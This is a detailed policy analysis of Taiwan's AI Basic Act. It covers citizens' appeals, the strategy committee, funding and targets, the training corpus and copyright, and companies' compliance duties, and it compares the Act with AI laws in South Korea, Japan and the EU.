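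The woman with the estranged son could proceed as follows:

1. **Find out what happened.** She can ask to see her file and whether the city used AI. The city may withhold drafts and preparatory papers, and might argue that the tool's mark is one of them. She can also ask for her personal data and have errors corrected under the Personal Data Protection Act.
2. **Appeal within 30 days.** The appeal body can consider whether the decision was appropriate as well as whether it was lawful. It normally has three months to decide and can take two more.
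3. **Go to court.** If the appeal fails, she has two months to sue. She can ask the administrative court to order the city to grant the payment or decide again.

Her best argument is that the city ignored the fact that her son doesn't support her, because it could win her the payment itself. A missing Article 19 assessment is also worth raising, but its legal effect is uncertain. If she can't manage without the money while the case continues, she can ask the court for a provisional order.

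The main obstacle to challenging a refusal is that the applicant may never learn that AI was involved. In June 2026, a contributor to the Liberty Times called on the government to set out clear responsibilities and remedies for its use of AI, in terms the public can understand. A city could start by stating in its refusal letters what the tool did, which official reviewed the case and how to request a fresh review by someone who hasn't seen the tool's output. It should also say that a complaint through a chatbot or feedback form may not count as an appeal, so that people don't miss the 30-day limit for appealing.

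## Steering, funding and supplying AI development

The AI Basic Act's promotional articles contain fewer new requirements than its protective ones, because the government was already planning and funding AI before 2026. The cabinet approved its first AI action plan in 2018. The Act adds a committee and national guidelines to steer this work, and a yearly public report on the results.

### The strategy committee

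Under Article 6, the premier convenes the strategy committee, which coordinates, promotes and supervises national AI policy. In the text from the Presidential Office, the members are academics and other experts, representatives of civil groups and industry, ministers without portfolio, heads of agencies or their representatives, and mayors and county magistrates. The committee must meet at least once a year and hold an extra meeting in an emergency or after a major event. The NSTC does the staff work.

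The article sets no quorum, does not reserve a specific number of seats for civil groups and does not require minutes to be published. It leaves "major event" undefined, so in practice the premier decides when an extra meeting is due. An AI-assisted attack that shut down hospitals would surely qualify. It is less clear whether the premier would have to call a meeting if a foreign company withdrew a model that several ministries relied on.

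The committee's main task is to produce the national AI development guidelines (國家人工智慧發展綱領). The cabinet announced the committee on 21 May 2026 and told the NSTC to draft the guidelines for its review (Chung, 2026, *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*). Focus Taiwan (2026) called them the country's first AI development blueprint.

Article 6 sets no date for adopting the guidelines. The clause that requires the committee to meet every year also requires it to review the guidelines, but it is unclear whether the review must be yearly too. If it must, the committee had to have a text to review by the end of 2026. No public report showed that the guidelines had been adopted by early December.

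The first meeting took place on 23 June. Premier Cho Jung-tai handed out letters of appointment and asked members for ideas on the guidelines, the broadcaster SETN reported. He also told them that AI policy could not stay within the central government and needed the industries and energy of the cities and counties. Two of the best-known local members, Taipei mayor Chiang Wan-an (蔣萬安) and Taichung mayor Lu Shiow-yen (盧秀燕), were absent, according to NOWnews. Both belong to the opposition KMT, but one missed meeting is weak evidence of a boycott. Lu's absence still mattered because Taichung was one of the cities that most needed guidance, and two months later it had no rules for its staff's use of AI.

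Local members sit on the committee because of the offices they hold, so elections change its membership. Lu's second and last term as mayor ends on 25 December 2026.

### What sovereign AI means

Cho made sovereign AI the government's strategic goal at the June meeting. The Central News Agency summarised the vision as a safe, trustworthy and responsible AI ecosystem based on Taiwanese data and on free and democratic values.

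Officials have defined AI sovereignty in different ways. In January 2025, NSTC deputy minister Lin Faa-jeng (林法正) described it as full autonomy over AI technology and infrastructure, including models, data and computing, according to the Taipei Times (2025). By September 2026, cabinet spokesperson Michelle Lee (李慧芝) was defining sovereign AI as a national capability with "strategic autonomy", a more modest aim. Tai Hao-chun (戴豪君), a scholar at Shih Hsin University, argued on the news site Newtalk that no country has to build everything itself, from chips to cloud services and models. He would start by identifying Taiwan's strengths and weaknesses.

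Tai's version is the only realistic one. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, but American companies design most of those used for AI and own most of the large models that run on them. A ministry could make the goal testable by asking what would stop working if a foreign supplier cut off access. A hospital that runs a foreign open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own machines could keep using it for years, even though the model was trained on little Taiwanese data. If the hospital instead rented a Taiwanese-trained model through a foreign cloud service, it might lose access the same day.

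The government chose education, medicine, finance and justice as demonstration fields for sovereign AI. Chan Fang-kuan (詹方冠), deputy head of the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency, described some of the projects in a speech that Yam News reported in June 2026:

- **Finance:** 16 financial institutions are working with the government, industry and academics on FinLLM, a language model that is meant to know Taiwan's financial rules and how to analyse a loan.
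- **Medicine:** Taiwanese systems can already read scans for lung cancer and for eye disease caused by diabetes. The next step is to let hospitals share data, with an optical network that sends images almost without delay.

The main programme in education is the AI Talent Ark. Justice is the awkward choice because the Ministry of Justice and its prosecutors answer to the premier but the courts do not. Premier Cho can order an AI pilot in a prosecutors' office, but he needs the Judicial Yuan's agreement to run one in a courtroom.

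Demonstrating AI is risky in all four fields, and MODA's examples of serious harm include cases from lending, medicine and school admissions. But public money gives ministries a form of control they otherwise lack, because a grant agreement binds whoever signs it, while a company may ignore guidance. The health ministry could, without a new statute, refuse to pay for a demonstration until the hospital has tested the system on local patients and agreed to keep logs.

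### The money

Under Article 10, the government is to support AI through subsidies, commissioned work, investment, awards, advice, and tax or financial incentives. None of these is new, and ministries still need a budget for every grant and a statute for every tax break. For example, parliament amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation in 2025, before it passed the AI Basic Act, so that the statute's investment tax credit also covers AI. A company that spends NT$100 million on qualifying systems can take up to NT$5 million off that year's income tax, subject to a cap.

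The largest programme is the ten AI infrastructure projects, named after the Ten Major Construction Projects of the 1970s. The cabinet plans to spend more than NT$130 billion on them over four years. In November 2026, Cho listed the AI Talent Ark separately, at about NT$11.7 billion for 2026 to 2029, according to 蕃新聞's *資訊月暨教育科技展開幕 卓榮泰：投入117億推AI人才方舟* (2026). MODA also has NT$10 billion for AI start-ups and had approved six cases by early March, the financial news site Anue reported. The announcements do not make clear whether the start-up money is part of the NT$130 billion, so adding these sums together could count it twice.

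The spending plans predate the Act. The cabinet introduced the ten projects in November 2025, and the first national cloud computing centre opened in Tainan on 12 December, eleven days before the Act passed, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Some of the money is also for technology outside Article 3's definition of AI. The technologies Chan singled out include robots, quantum computing and silicon photonics, which uses light instead of electricity to move data between chips. He expects silicon photonics to make transmission eight times as fast and cut its power use by 80%. This would help data centres, but silicon photonics involves no machine learning.

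Article 9 requires the government to budget generously within its means, but parliament decides how much funding it gets. On 17 September 2026, parliament was expected to finish the 2026 central government budget within days, Newtalk reported. Under Article 54 of the Budget Act, agencies generally can't start new programmes until parliament has passed the year's budget. Even if the government proposes generous funding, as Article 9 requires, a late budget can therefore delay new AI programmes for most of a year.

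### Targets and the annual report

Chan's speech also contained the main numerical targets.

| Subject | Starting point | Target for 2028 | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector computing power | 124 petaflops | 449 petaflops | What precision it assumes and who gets to use the machines |
| AI talent | Not given | 400,000 trained or recruited | How many different people this is |
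| AI adoption in manufacturing | About 20% | 50% | What counts as adoption |

A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, but how many petaflops a chip delivers depends on how precise the calculations are. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, reaches about 0.07 petaflops at the high precision that scientific simulations need and about 1 at a lower precision that is enough for training AI. The target of 449 petaflops could therefore mean about 6,700 of these chips or only 450. Chan said that Taiwan's total of 208.6 petaflops in 2025 ranked 13th in the world, which suggests the high-precision measure used in the usual ranking of supercomputers. The target is also less ambitious than it looks, because in January 2025 the NSTC was already aiming for 480 petaflops by 2029.

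For comparison, Chan noted that South Korea has announced the purchase of 260,000 AI chips. Most will go to companies, so the figure is not directly comparable with a public-sector target, but the gap is still large.

The talent target counts attendances (人次) rather than people, so a teacher who takes three courses adds three to the total. The adoption target has a similar weakness, because it might count a factory where one clerk uses a chatbot the same as one where AI inspects every circuit board.

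The annual report under Article 10 should address such problems. The government must set up a yearly reporting system and publish results and an evaluation, so that it can decide which policies to continue and where to move money. The Act does not specify who writes the report, what format it takes or when the first one is due. It is unclear whether a report has appeared. Neither Chan in June nor Cho in November mentioned one when they reviewed the spending and targets. Since the Act took effect in January 2026, a report on its first full year could reasonably come out in 2027.

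Such reports easily turn into lists of grants paid and courses held, but evaluating a programme means estimating what would have happened without it. In a hypothetical programme, 1,000 factories apply for help with AI, and the economic affairs ministry chooses 400 by lottery and spends NT$1 million on each. Two years later, 240 of the 400 use AI (60%), but so do 300 of the 600 that got no help (50%). The ministry could report 240 successes at NT$1.7 million each, but the programme raised adoption by only ten percentage points, or about 40 factories, at NT$10 million each. It may still be worth having, but legislators need to know the cost per additional factory before renewing it.

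### Test environments

Article 11 allows sector authorities to set up test environments for innovative AI products and services. It does not suspend any other law, so if a test would break an existing rule, the authority needs a statute that lets it grant an exemption.

Taiwan has two such statutes, both from 2018, one for financial technology and the other for driverless vehicles, including drones and boats. Under each, a company can apply to test a service that current law would not allow, with limits on time and scale and protection for participants. A financial trial normally lasts up to a year, plus one extension of up to six months. It can run for three years in total if parliament would have to change a law for the service to continue. This longer limit is the most useful feature of the model because it links the trial to a decision about the law.

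Existing law leaves gaps for trials of hospital robots. Chan named medical care among the priorities for AI robots, along with catering, logistics and disaster relief, and the government plans to build up two robot centres in Tainan, at Shalun and Liujia. A robot that carries blood samples within a hospital probably breaks no rule, so the health ministry could simply supervise the trial. If the robot also drew the blood, the trial would conflict with the laws on who may practise medicine. Neither of the 2018 statutes would help, so the ministry would have to ask parliament for a third.

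The research exemption in Article 17 would not apply to such a trial. If the robot injured a patient, the special liability rules would therefore cover that patient, provided the use was high-risk and the government had written the rules by then. Until the government writes them, a ministry can make insurance a condition of taking part.

### The training corpus

Article 13 requires the government to set up ways to open, share and reuse data. The government must also try to improve the quality and quantity of Taiwanese training data, so that models' training and output reflect the country's cultures and respect intellectual property.

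MODA's main answer is the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus (臺灣主權AI訓練語料庫), a collection of text that developers can use to train models. In July 2026, the Hakka Affairs Council supplied the corpus's first Hakka material, about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Anue. Hakka is the Chinese language of the Hakka people, a large minority in Taiwan, and few models handle it well.

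If a typical book has 100,000 tokens, the addition equals about 200 books. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or 750,000 times as many. A corpus this small can't produce a large model by itself, but developers can use it to adapt an existing one and hold part of it back to test whether the model has learned anything. The token count also doesn't show how much of the text is in Hakka. The council supplied publications, archives and research reports as well as language resources, and some of these may be in Mandarin.

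At an event on 15 September, MODA asked the public for material. Digital Minister Lin Yi-jing gave two of his own books, and several well-known writers, publishers and e-book platforms signed consent forms. The quantity was mostly symbolic, but developers who train on these books have written permission to do so.

The corpus depends on licence terms, which Chan listed in June among the legal measures the government was working on. Good terms have to settle questions that ordinary publishing contracts never raised, such as whether a foreign company can train on the text and sell the resulting model, and whether a chatbot may write a new story in the style of a living author who donated a novel. If an author later withdraws a book, the curator can delete it from the corpus, but models already trained on it will remain in use. The terms should state this so that authors know before they sign.

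Chan also mentioned legislation on the innovative use of data. Such a law would make the most difference for personal records held by public bodies, for which the Constitutional Court has required a clear statutory basis and a right to opt out of further uses. The main obstacles to using public data that contain nothing personal or confidential, such as bus timetables and rainfall measurements, are poor formats and missing documentation, which ministries can fix without a new law.

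### Copyright

Donated books do not settle what developers may do with all the others. To train a model, a developer copies the text, and copying needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Taiwan's Copyright Act has no exception written for AI training. Developers would have to rely on Article 65, the general clause on fair use, which tells courts to consider:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial
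- the nature of the work
- how much of it the user took
- the effect on the work's market and value.

The result is hard to predict because most cases fall somewhere between strong and weak. A university that trained a small model on old newspapers to study how Taiwanese Mandarin has changed would have a good case. A company that copied 10,000 current novels to sell a story-writing service would have a weak one, since it used whole works and its product competes with them.

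Developers' best argument for a broader exception is that it would help small companies. Ko Ju-chun told parliament in 2025 that start-ups could not match what OpenAI pays for content. If developers can't afford Taiwanese text, models will learn their Chinese mainly from writing published in China. Japan allows copying for data analysis, including AI training, unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner's interests, and the EU allows it unless the owner has reserved the right.

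Authors can reply that they did not cause the shortage of money and should not have to pay for it. The risks in MODA's framework include creators' loss of income to cheap imitation. An opt-out such as the EU's also puts the burden on individual writers, many of whom will not know that it exists. A collective licence, under which developers pay a fee and a society divides it among authors, would address the complaint about income and spare developers thousands of separate negotiations. It would still not satisfy authors who object to training at any price, unless they could refuse. Chang does not think the government can avoid the question, and wants the law to give every side a reasonable share of the benefits.

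Publishers and authors may also disagree over who can license a book for AI training. Under Article 37 of the Copyright Act, anything that a licence leaves unclear counts as not licensed. A 2010 contract that let a publisher print a novel and sell it as an e-book probably did not cover AI training. If so, the publisher would need the author's permission to put the novel in the corpus. The corpus is meant to avoid unlicensed text, so MODA should check who holds the training rights to each book.

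In June, the government was also preparing guidelines on copyright and generative AI. These can show developers how officials interpret Article 65, but judges don't have to follow that interpretation, and only parliament can create a new exception.

### The NSTC's two roles

The NSTC pays for AI research, expands the national supercomputers, drafts the guidelines and staffs the committee that reviews them. It is also the lead authority for the Act, and ministries must consult it when they fill a gap in the law under Article 18.

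This makes sense because the council knows the technology and can see what research each ministry supports. It also has little power to be lenient with anyone, since it doesn't license products or decide which uses are high-risk.

The NSTC has a conflict of interest when it must judge its own work. Suppose it has funded a hospital's AI system for deciding which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and the health ministry finds that no rule covers such systems. The ministry must then ask the NSTC how to interpret the law for a project that the NSTC wants to succeed. The same conflict arises in the annual report if the NSTC evaluates programs it designed.

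The United States faced a stronger version of this problem with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in 1974 and made a separate regulator responsible for safety. The NSTC does not license anything, but the comparison would be much closer if Taiwan later gave it power to approve AI systems.

Handing the lead back to MODA would not remove the conflict either, because MODA runs the corpus and finances start-ups while also writing the risk framework. A more practical remedy would be to have outside evaluators write the annual report's assessment, and to publish the NSTC's advice under Article 18 with any grants the NSTC has made to the project concerned. The National Audit Office, which is under the Control Yuan, not the cabinet, can already examine how agencies spend the money.

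The timetable favours promoting AI over regulating it, whichever body is in charge. The government wants AI adoption in manufacturing to rise from about 20% to 50% by 2028, and the deadline for bringing the rules into line with the Act is January 2028. Many factories will therefore have installed their systems before the labour ministry and others finish deciding what those systems may do. It is harder to change a camera system that already times workers' breaks than to set conditions before a factory buys it.

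### The reply to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the advance of their most capable models and to accept independent safety assessments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Taiwan's economy depends on the chips and servers those companies buy, so its government had to respond.

NSTC head Wu Cheng-wen said on 16 September that Taiwan must ensure human autonomy in both developing and using AI, according to the Epoch Times. The cabinet's reply the next day was mostly about industry. Lee called AI an important global trend and said the government would continue the ten projects and keep Taiwan's key place in the supply chain, Newtalk reported. She repeated Cho's statement that computing power is national power, and cited the AI Basic Act and its seven principles as proof that the government took governance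 seriously. The economic affairs ministry added that demand was still strong.

NSTC deputy head Su Chen-kang (蘇振綱) was the only one to give a date in his answer. He said the government would use the two years after the Act's passage to set up risk management and data governance for both developing AI models and using them in each industry. This goes further than the Act requires. MODA's risk framework classifies uses of AI, and the Act does not require any ministry to supervise how a company trains a model.

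Later that month, Deputy Digital Minister Hou Yi-hsiu told an audience in New York that every country has to spread AI widely and use it safely. According to Newtalk, she presented sovereign AI and training as Taiwan's way of spreading AI, with projects in rural schools, farms and care homes. She presented the Act and the risk framework as its way of using AI safely. She also said Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips and AI servers.

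Understandably, the government did not endorse a slowdown. Taiwanese companies do not train the models Amodei was talking about, so a pause at home would have changed little, while a fall in orders would have hurt. But in their reported replies, Lee and Su did not address the other half of his proposal, independent safety assessment, which would cost Taiwan's chipmakers nothing. MODA's evaluation centre already tests language models, so the government could ask foreign suppliers to submit new models to it before ministries buy them.

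## What companies should do now, in Taiwan and abroad

The AI Basic Act gives companies in Taiwan almost no new legal duties today, so older laws matter more. For example, a shop whose chatbot leaks customers' addresses can still break the Personal Data Protection Act.

Companies still have reasons to prepare. Sector authorities have until January 2028 to bring their rules into line with the Act, and some of those rules will probably bind companies. Government agencies may question suppliers sooner, because Article 19 requires agencies to assess the AI they use, which they can rarely do without the supplier's help. Baker McKenzie advises suppliers to have model documentation and test results ready, along with notices and warnings for high-risk uses. MODA's framework also suggests that sector authorities could give companies with self-regulation codes priority in government purchasing. The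 authorities don't have to do this, so companies should read the tender documents before spending money on a code.

### Preparing in order

In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), the Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (이광욱) advises companies to list the AI they already use before they set up an ethics committee. This is good advice in Taiwan too, since every later step depends on that list.

1. List the AI uses. For each one, record the supplier, the department, the purpose, the data that go in, whether customers see the output, how much it influences decisions and who checks it. Include tools that staff use without permission, such as a free chatbot into which a salesperson pastes clients' emails.
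2. Find the authority for each use. This depends on the use more than on the company's industry. A hospital's diagnostic software is a matter for the health ministry, but the tool that scores its job applicants is a matter for the labour ministry. If no ministry is obvious, note the candidates and ask MODA.
3. Estimate whether the authority would call the use high-risk. Go through MODA's 20 types of risk, assume that every safeguard fails, and ask whether serious harm could follow. One "yes" is enough. Label the answer as an estimate, because only the authority can make the finding.
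4. Keep records. Save each model version, its test results and any complaints. For uses that are probably high-risk, also log what the system recommended and what the person then did.
5. Assign human review. Name someone who can overrule the system and has time to do it. Suppose a clinic's chatbot has 2,000 conversations a day and flags 3% as possibly urgent. A nurse who spends four minutes on each of those 60 conversations needs four hours, so half an hour at the end of a shift would not be a real review.
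6. Settle liability in contracts. The supplier should agree to announce model changes in advance, hand over logs after an accident and pay a fixed share of any damages.

The Act sets no period for keeping records. South Korea requires companies to keep compliance documents for high-impact systems for five years, which is a reasonable default. But Article 197 of Taiwan's Civil Code allows an injured person to sue up to ten years after the wrongful act, if they sue within two years of learning about the injury and who caused it. So a maker of medical software should keep versions and test results for ten years. Logs that contain personal data need stricter access and a deletion date, because the Personal Data Protection Act does not allow companies to keep such data only because it might be useful later.

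A business cannot use a contract to limit its product liability to consumers or third parties in advance, because Article 10-1 of the Consumer Protection Act forbids it. An injured customer can still sue the company that sold the product, which must then recover the money from its supplier.

### What is worth doing before the rules exist

Companies should start keeping records immediately because they can't do it retroactively. If a patient sues in 2029 over advice from 2027, the company can't recreate the model version that gave the advice unless it saved a copy. The list and the human review are also useful under current law, whatever the ministries decide later.

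Contracts are also urgent because they can outlast the January 2028 deadline. A three-year contract signed in December 2026 will run until December 2029, so it should include a clause that lets the parties renegotiate the terms if a sector authority introduces new duties.

Companies can wait to settle the wording of high-risk warnings, because each authority may require its own text. Insurance designed for the Article 17 scheme can also wait, because the government has not chosen a scheme. Certification can usually wait too. Of the two international standards that MODA's framework mentions, auditors can certify a company under ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, while ISO 23894 only gives guidance on risk. A certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI, but its chatbot can still give bad medical advice. Certification is worth the cost mainly when a customer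 asks for it.

Companies should not wait for a rule before testing a product that could injure someone. They should also start telling customers when they are talking to AI. This costs little, fits the transparency principle in Article 4, and is already required by law in South Korea and the EU.

Small companies can do much less. A restaurant that uses AI to translate its menu needs a one-line entry in its list and a person who checks the allergy information.

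### The law in South Korea, Japan and the EU

For an exporter, foreign laws may create more work than Taiwan's. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Government bodies | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it, including foreign ones that affect Korean users | Mainly the government; companies are expected to cooperate | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors, including foreign ones whose systems or outputs reach the EU |
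| How the law defines risk | A sector authority finds that a use could cause serious harm, ignoring safeguards | "High-impact" AI: a listed field plus a possible significant effect on life, safety or basic rights | No risk categories | Banned practices, high-risk systems, and transparency duties for some others |
| Rules for the most capable models | None | Risk management and incident reports | None | Assessment and reduction of large-scale risks, and incident reports |
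| Labelling | Warnings on high-risk products, after a finding | Notice that a service uses AI; labels on generated content | No duty in the AI law | Chatbots must identify themselves; labels on deepfakes; machine-readable marks on generated content |
| Penalties | None | Fines up to KRW 30 million, generally deferred for at least the first year | None | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
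| Main dates | In force January 2026; sector rules due January 2028 | In force 22 January 2026; amended from 21 July 2026 | Passed May 2025; fully in force September 2025 | General-purpose models August 2025; transparency August 2026; high-risk systems December 2027 and August 2028 |

**South Korea's** law covers both developers and companies that build other firms' AI into their own services. According to Eichen's guide to the law, a company deciding whether its system is high-impact first checks whether the system works in a listed field, such as health care, energy, hiring or lending, and then judges whether the effect on people could be significant. In many fields, a system is not high-impact if a person with real authority reviews the output and makes the final decision.

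Taiwan's test ignores safeguards, which makes it nearly the opposite of South Korea's. A recruitment tool might not be high-impact in South Korea if a recruiter properly reviews its scores, but it could still be high-risk in Taiwan. A company can therefore use the same evidence in both countries, but it needs to reach a separate conclusion for each.

Korean companies have found the law hard to apply. ETNews reported that the government's help desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, 212 of them (46%) about transparency. In October the country's main business federation asked for 19 changes. According to Busan Ilbo, it objected that AI used only inside a company could face the same rules as services for customers. Lee writes that summarising internal documents with AI does not by itself bring a company under the law. Eichen describes a narrower exclusion, for internal experiments,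 testing and reference, which may explain the federation's concern.

The grace period is also unclear. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, says the science ministry will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths. The law firm Shin & Kim says the deferral also covers corrective orders, but Eichen thinks the ministry can still issue them. The deferral could end as early as 22 January 2027, so a company entering the market now should comply from the start.

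Many of the later changes promote AI. The July amendment tells public bodies to consider AI products first and adds support for people who have difficulty using AI, Edaily reported. Further amendments are likely. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026), Ahn Se-jun (안세준) counted nine bills in about six weeks. One would make companies set limits on what an AI agent may do before they release it, and another would exempt simple photo editing from labeling. In November the national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should consider amending existing laws before proposing new ones, as Park Jong-jin (박종진) reports in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다* (2026). Over 29 months, legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI.

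**Japan.** MediaLaws describes the 2025 law as one that promotes AI and relies on voluntary cooperation and companies' concern for their reputation. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice, but it can't fine anyone under this law. As in Taiwan, a company's binding duties come from other statutes.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for hiring, education, credit and similar uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

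Other parts of the EU AI Act already apply. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot began the same day. On 2 December a ban took effect on systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the law firm Cooley, the ban also covers general image generators if such results are foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A Taiwanese company that offers an image app in Europe should check now whether the ban covers it.

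Penalties can be much larger in the EU than in South Korea. South Korea's maximum is about US$22,000, by the conversion in Chiang and Chan's *Lessons from South Korea as Taiwan prepares AI basic law*. Massa, Grech and Scicluna put the EU's limit for breaking the transparency rules at 3% of turnover, so a company with €1 billion in turnover could be fined up to €30 million. EU authorities can also order a company to withdraw a system from the market, according to the consultancy EY. Withdrawal may hurt a small exporter more than a fine.

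### A medical chatbot in four markets

Suppose a company in Taipei sells an app that patients use without a doctor's involvement. They enter their symptoms, and the app suggests likely causes and whether to see a doctor that day. The company adapted a language model from abroad and updates the app every month.

In **Taiwan**, the app needs a licence under the Medical Devices Act because it helps diagnose disease. The health ministry has not formally classified such chatbots under the AI Basic Act, but it would probably call this one high-risk. MODA's examples of serious harm include AI that spreads unlawful medical guidance. A high-risk classification would add a warning requirement and, eventually, special liability rules.

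In **South Korea**, the company needs permits for both its business and its product under the Digital Medical Products Act (Choi, Kim and colleagues, *Digital Healthcare 2025*, 2025). The drug safety ministry issued an approval guideline for generative AI devices in January 2025. It sets separate criteria for apps that contain a large general model and apps that only use one (Shin & Kim), so the company must know how its app is built.

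The Korean AI law also applies. Under it, whether a medical device is high-impact depends on the device's class, and adding a doctor would not change that. If the app is high-impact, the company must manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human supervision and keep documents. A local representative is required only from a million daily users, KRW 10 billion in AI revenue or KRW 1 trillion in total revenue. With, say, 200,000 daily Korean users and modest revenue, the company would not need one, but the other duties would still apply.

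If the company sells the app through hospitals instead, it is harder to tell who owes which duties to whom. Chiang and Chan describe the same difficulty with diagnostic systems, where the software developer, the device maker, the hospital, the doctor and the patient might each count as the "user" or as someone who owes duties to the user. A contract should state which company notifies the patient.

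In **Japan**, software that diagnoses disease generally needs approval or certification under the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act. The AI promotion law adds no approval or labelling requirements and no fines.

In the **EU**, the app is a medical device that an outside body must check before sale because of its risk class. That requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028, because the two sets of rules apply together, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that the device industry asked for a single route through device law but did not get it. The Commission can still switch off AI Act requirements that device law already covers, and a pending revision of device law could reduce the overlap further. The company must already tell patients that they are talking to AI and put machine-readable marks on the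 text the app generates.

The EU lets companies keep selling high-risk systems that were lawfully on the market before the deadline, as long as their design does not change significantly. This exception would be of little use for an app that changes every month. The company should assume that the full rules will apply from August 2028.

Most of the company's work in all four markets therefore comes from medical device law. Of the AI laws, the EU's adds the most work and Taiwan's AI Basic Act the least, so the company should prepare its main technical file for the EU. Taylor Wessing recommends adding the AI requirements to the existing device quality system, which is sensible because the company can then use one set of tests for both sets of rules. The company can adapt the EU file for the other three markets, starting with Korea's notices and risk plan because those duties already apply.

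If the chatbot only booked appointments, device law would no longer apply in any of the four markets. Most of the remaining work would be data protection and the AI notices that South Korea and the EU require. But the company can't avoid device law by calling a symptom checker a "wellness assistant", because regulators look at what a product is for.

### No rules for the most capable models

Taiwan's Act has no specific rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its risk test applies to uses rather than models, and the special liability rules do not cover research before real-world use. Japan's law has no rules for frontier models either.

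South Korea's rules cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, if they are also state of the art and could have widespread effects on life, safety or basic rights. Their developers must update risk assessments every quarter and report a serious safety incident to the science ministry within 24 hours. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that computing power. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that developers of such models must address, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

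A Korean-style threshold would apply to hardly anyone in Taiwan. Even if the government's 2028 computing target means 6,700 Nvidia H100 chips, training one model large enough to meet the threshold would take all of them about 14 months at 40% of their top speed. No public developer will use all the chips on one model for that long.

The gap matters more for foreign models that Taiwanese hospitals, banks and ministries use. MODA's list of risks includes dangerous capabilities, so a sector authority can consider them when it assesses a particular use. But no ministry is responsible for assessing the model itself, and the Act does not require a foreign developer to tell Taiwan about an incident that it must report in Seoul or Brussels. Ministries could partly close the gap by requiring incident reports in their purchasing contracts.

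Under the Korean guidelines, a company that substantially modifies a frontier model may take on the developer's duties, and building the model into a high-impact system can count as a substantial modification. If the chatbot company's foreign supplier has a model above the threshold, the company needs a contract that settles who does the risk assessments and who notifies the ministry within 24 hours. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to the companies that build on them, and a Taiwanese buyer can ask for the same documents.

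South Korea's rules may still change. Kim Sung-won (김성원) and other legislators consider the present law too general on models that threaten national security or public safety, and have proposed a bill that would let the state designate and manage such models.

### Can Taiwan's Act be a model for Asia?

*Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* (Mok and Chu, 2026) argues that other countries could follow Taiwan, beginning with Japan. It is wrong about Japan, whose parliament passed an AI law seven months before Taiwan did. Its case for a light law is stronger. Such a law costs companies less, leaves room for stricter rules once governments know more, and lets ministries adapt those rules to each field.

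South Korea's experience partly supports this argument. Companies there are still unsure which systems are high-impact, even with a decree and detailed guidelines. In November 2026, ZDNet Korea reported, a lawyer told a seminar that it was also still unclear who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident. But Korean companies have duties to ask a help desk about, and Taiwanese companies have fewer questions partly because nobody has told them what to do.

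The EU's delay also helps the case for a light law. The EU's rules for high-risk AI in hiring and credit will now start only about six weeks before Taiwan's deadline for sector rules, so a job applicant in Berlin may wait almost as long for protection as one in Taipei. But the EU has already written its duties and set fines for breaching them, while Taiwan's ministries may produce only guidance, or nothing.

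Taiwan's light law also saves companies less than it seems to. The chatbot company saves almost nothing, because it has to meet the Korean and European rules anyway. Companies that sell only in Taiwan save the most, but they can't be sure what the rules will be in 2028.

Mok and Chu concede that the Act may do too little for digital rights and that civil society's role is unclear. MediaLaws describes the Act's omissions as deliberate, shaped by Taiwan's semiconductor industry and close ties between government and business. A country without these conditions has less reason to make the same omissions.

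A report that the Taipei Times covered in 2024 called Taiwan a "rule-taking" country and predicted that its exclusion from many international bodies would limit its influence on global AI policy. That would make it hard for Taiwan to promote its law abroad, though neighbouring countries can copy a good law without a treaty or summit.

Whether another country should copy Taiwan's act depends mostly on its other laws. Taiwan can leave a medical chatbot out of its AI law because a regulator already licenses medical devices and the Consumer Protection Act makes manufacturers strictly liable. In a country with neither safeguard, patients would have only the act's seven principles and a committee to protect them. The most useful parts to copy are the two-year deadline for reviewing old laws and the government's duty to assess its own AI. A country that adopts them should also require ministries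 to publish the results, which Taiwan did not require.
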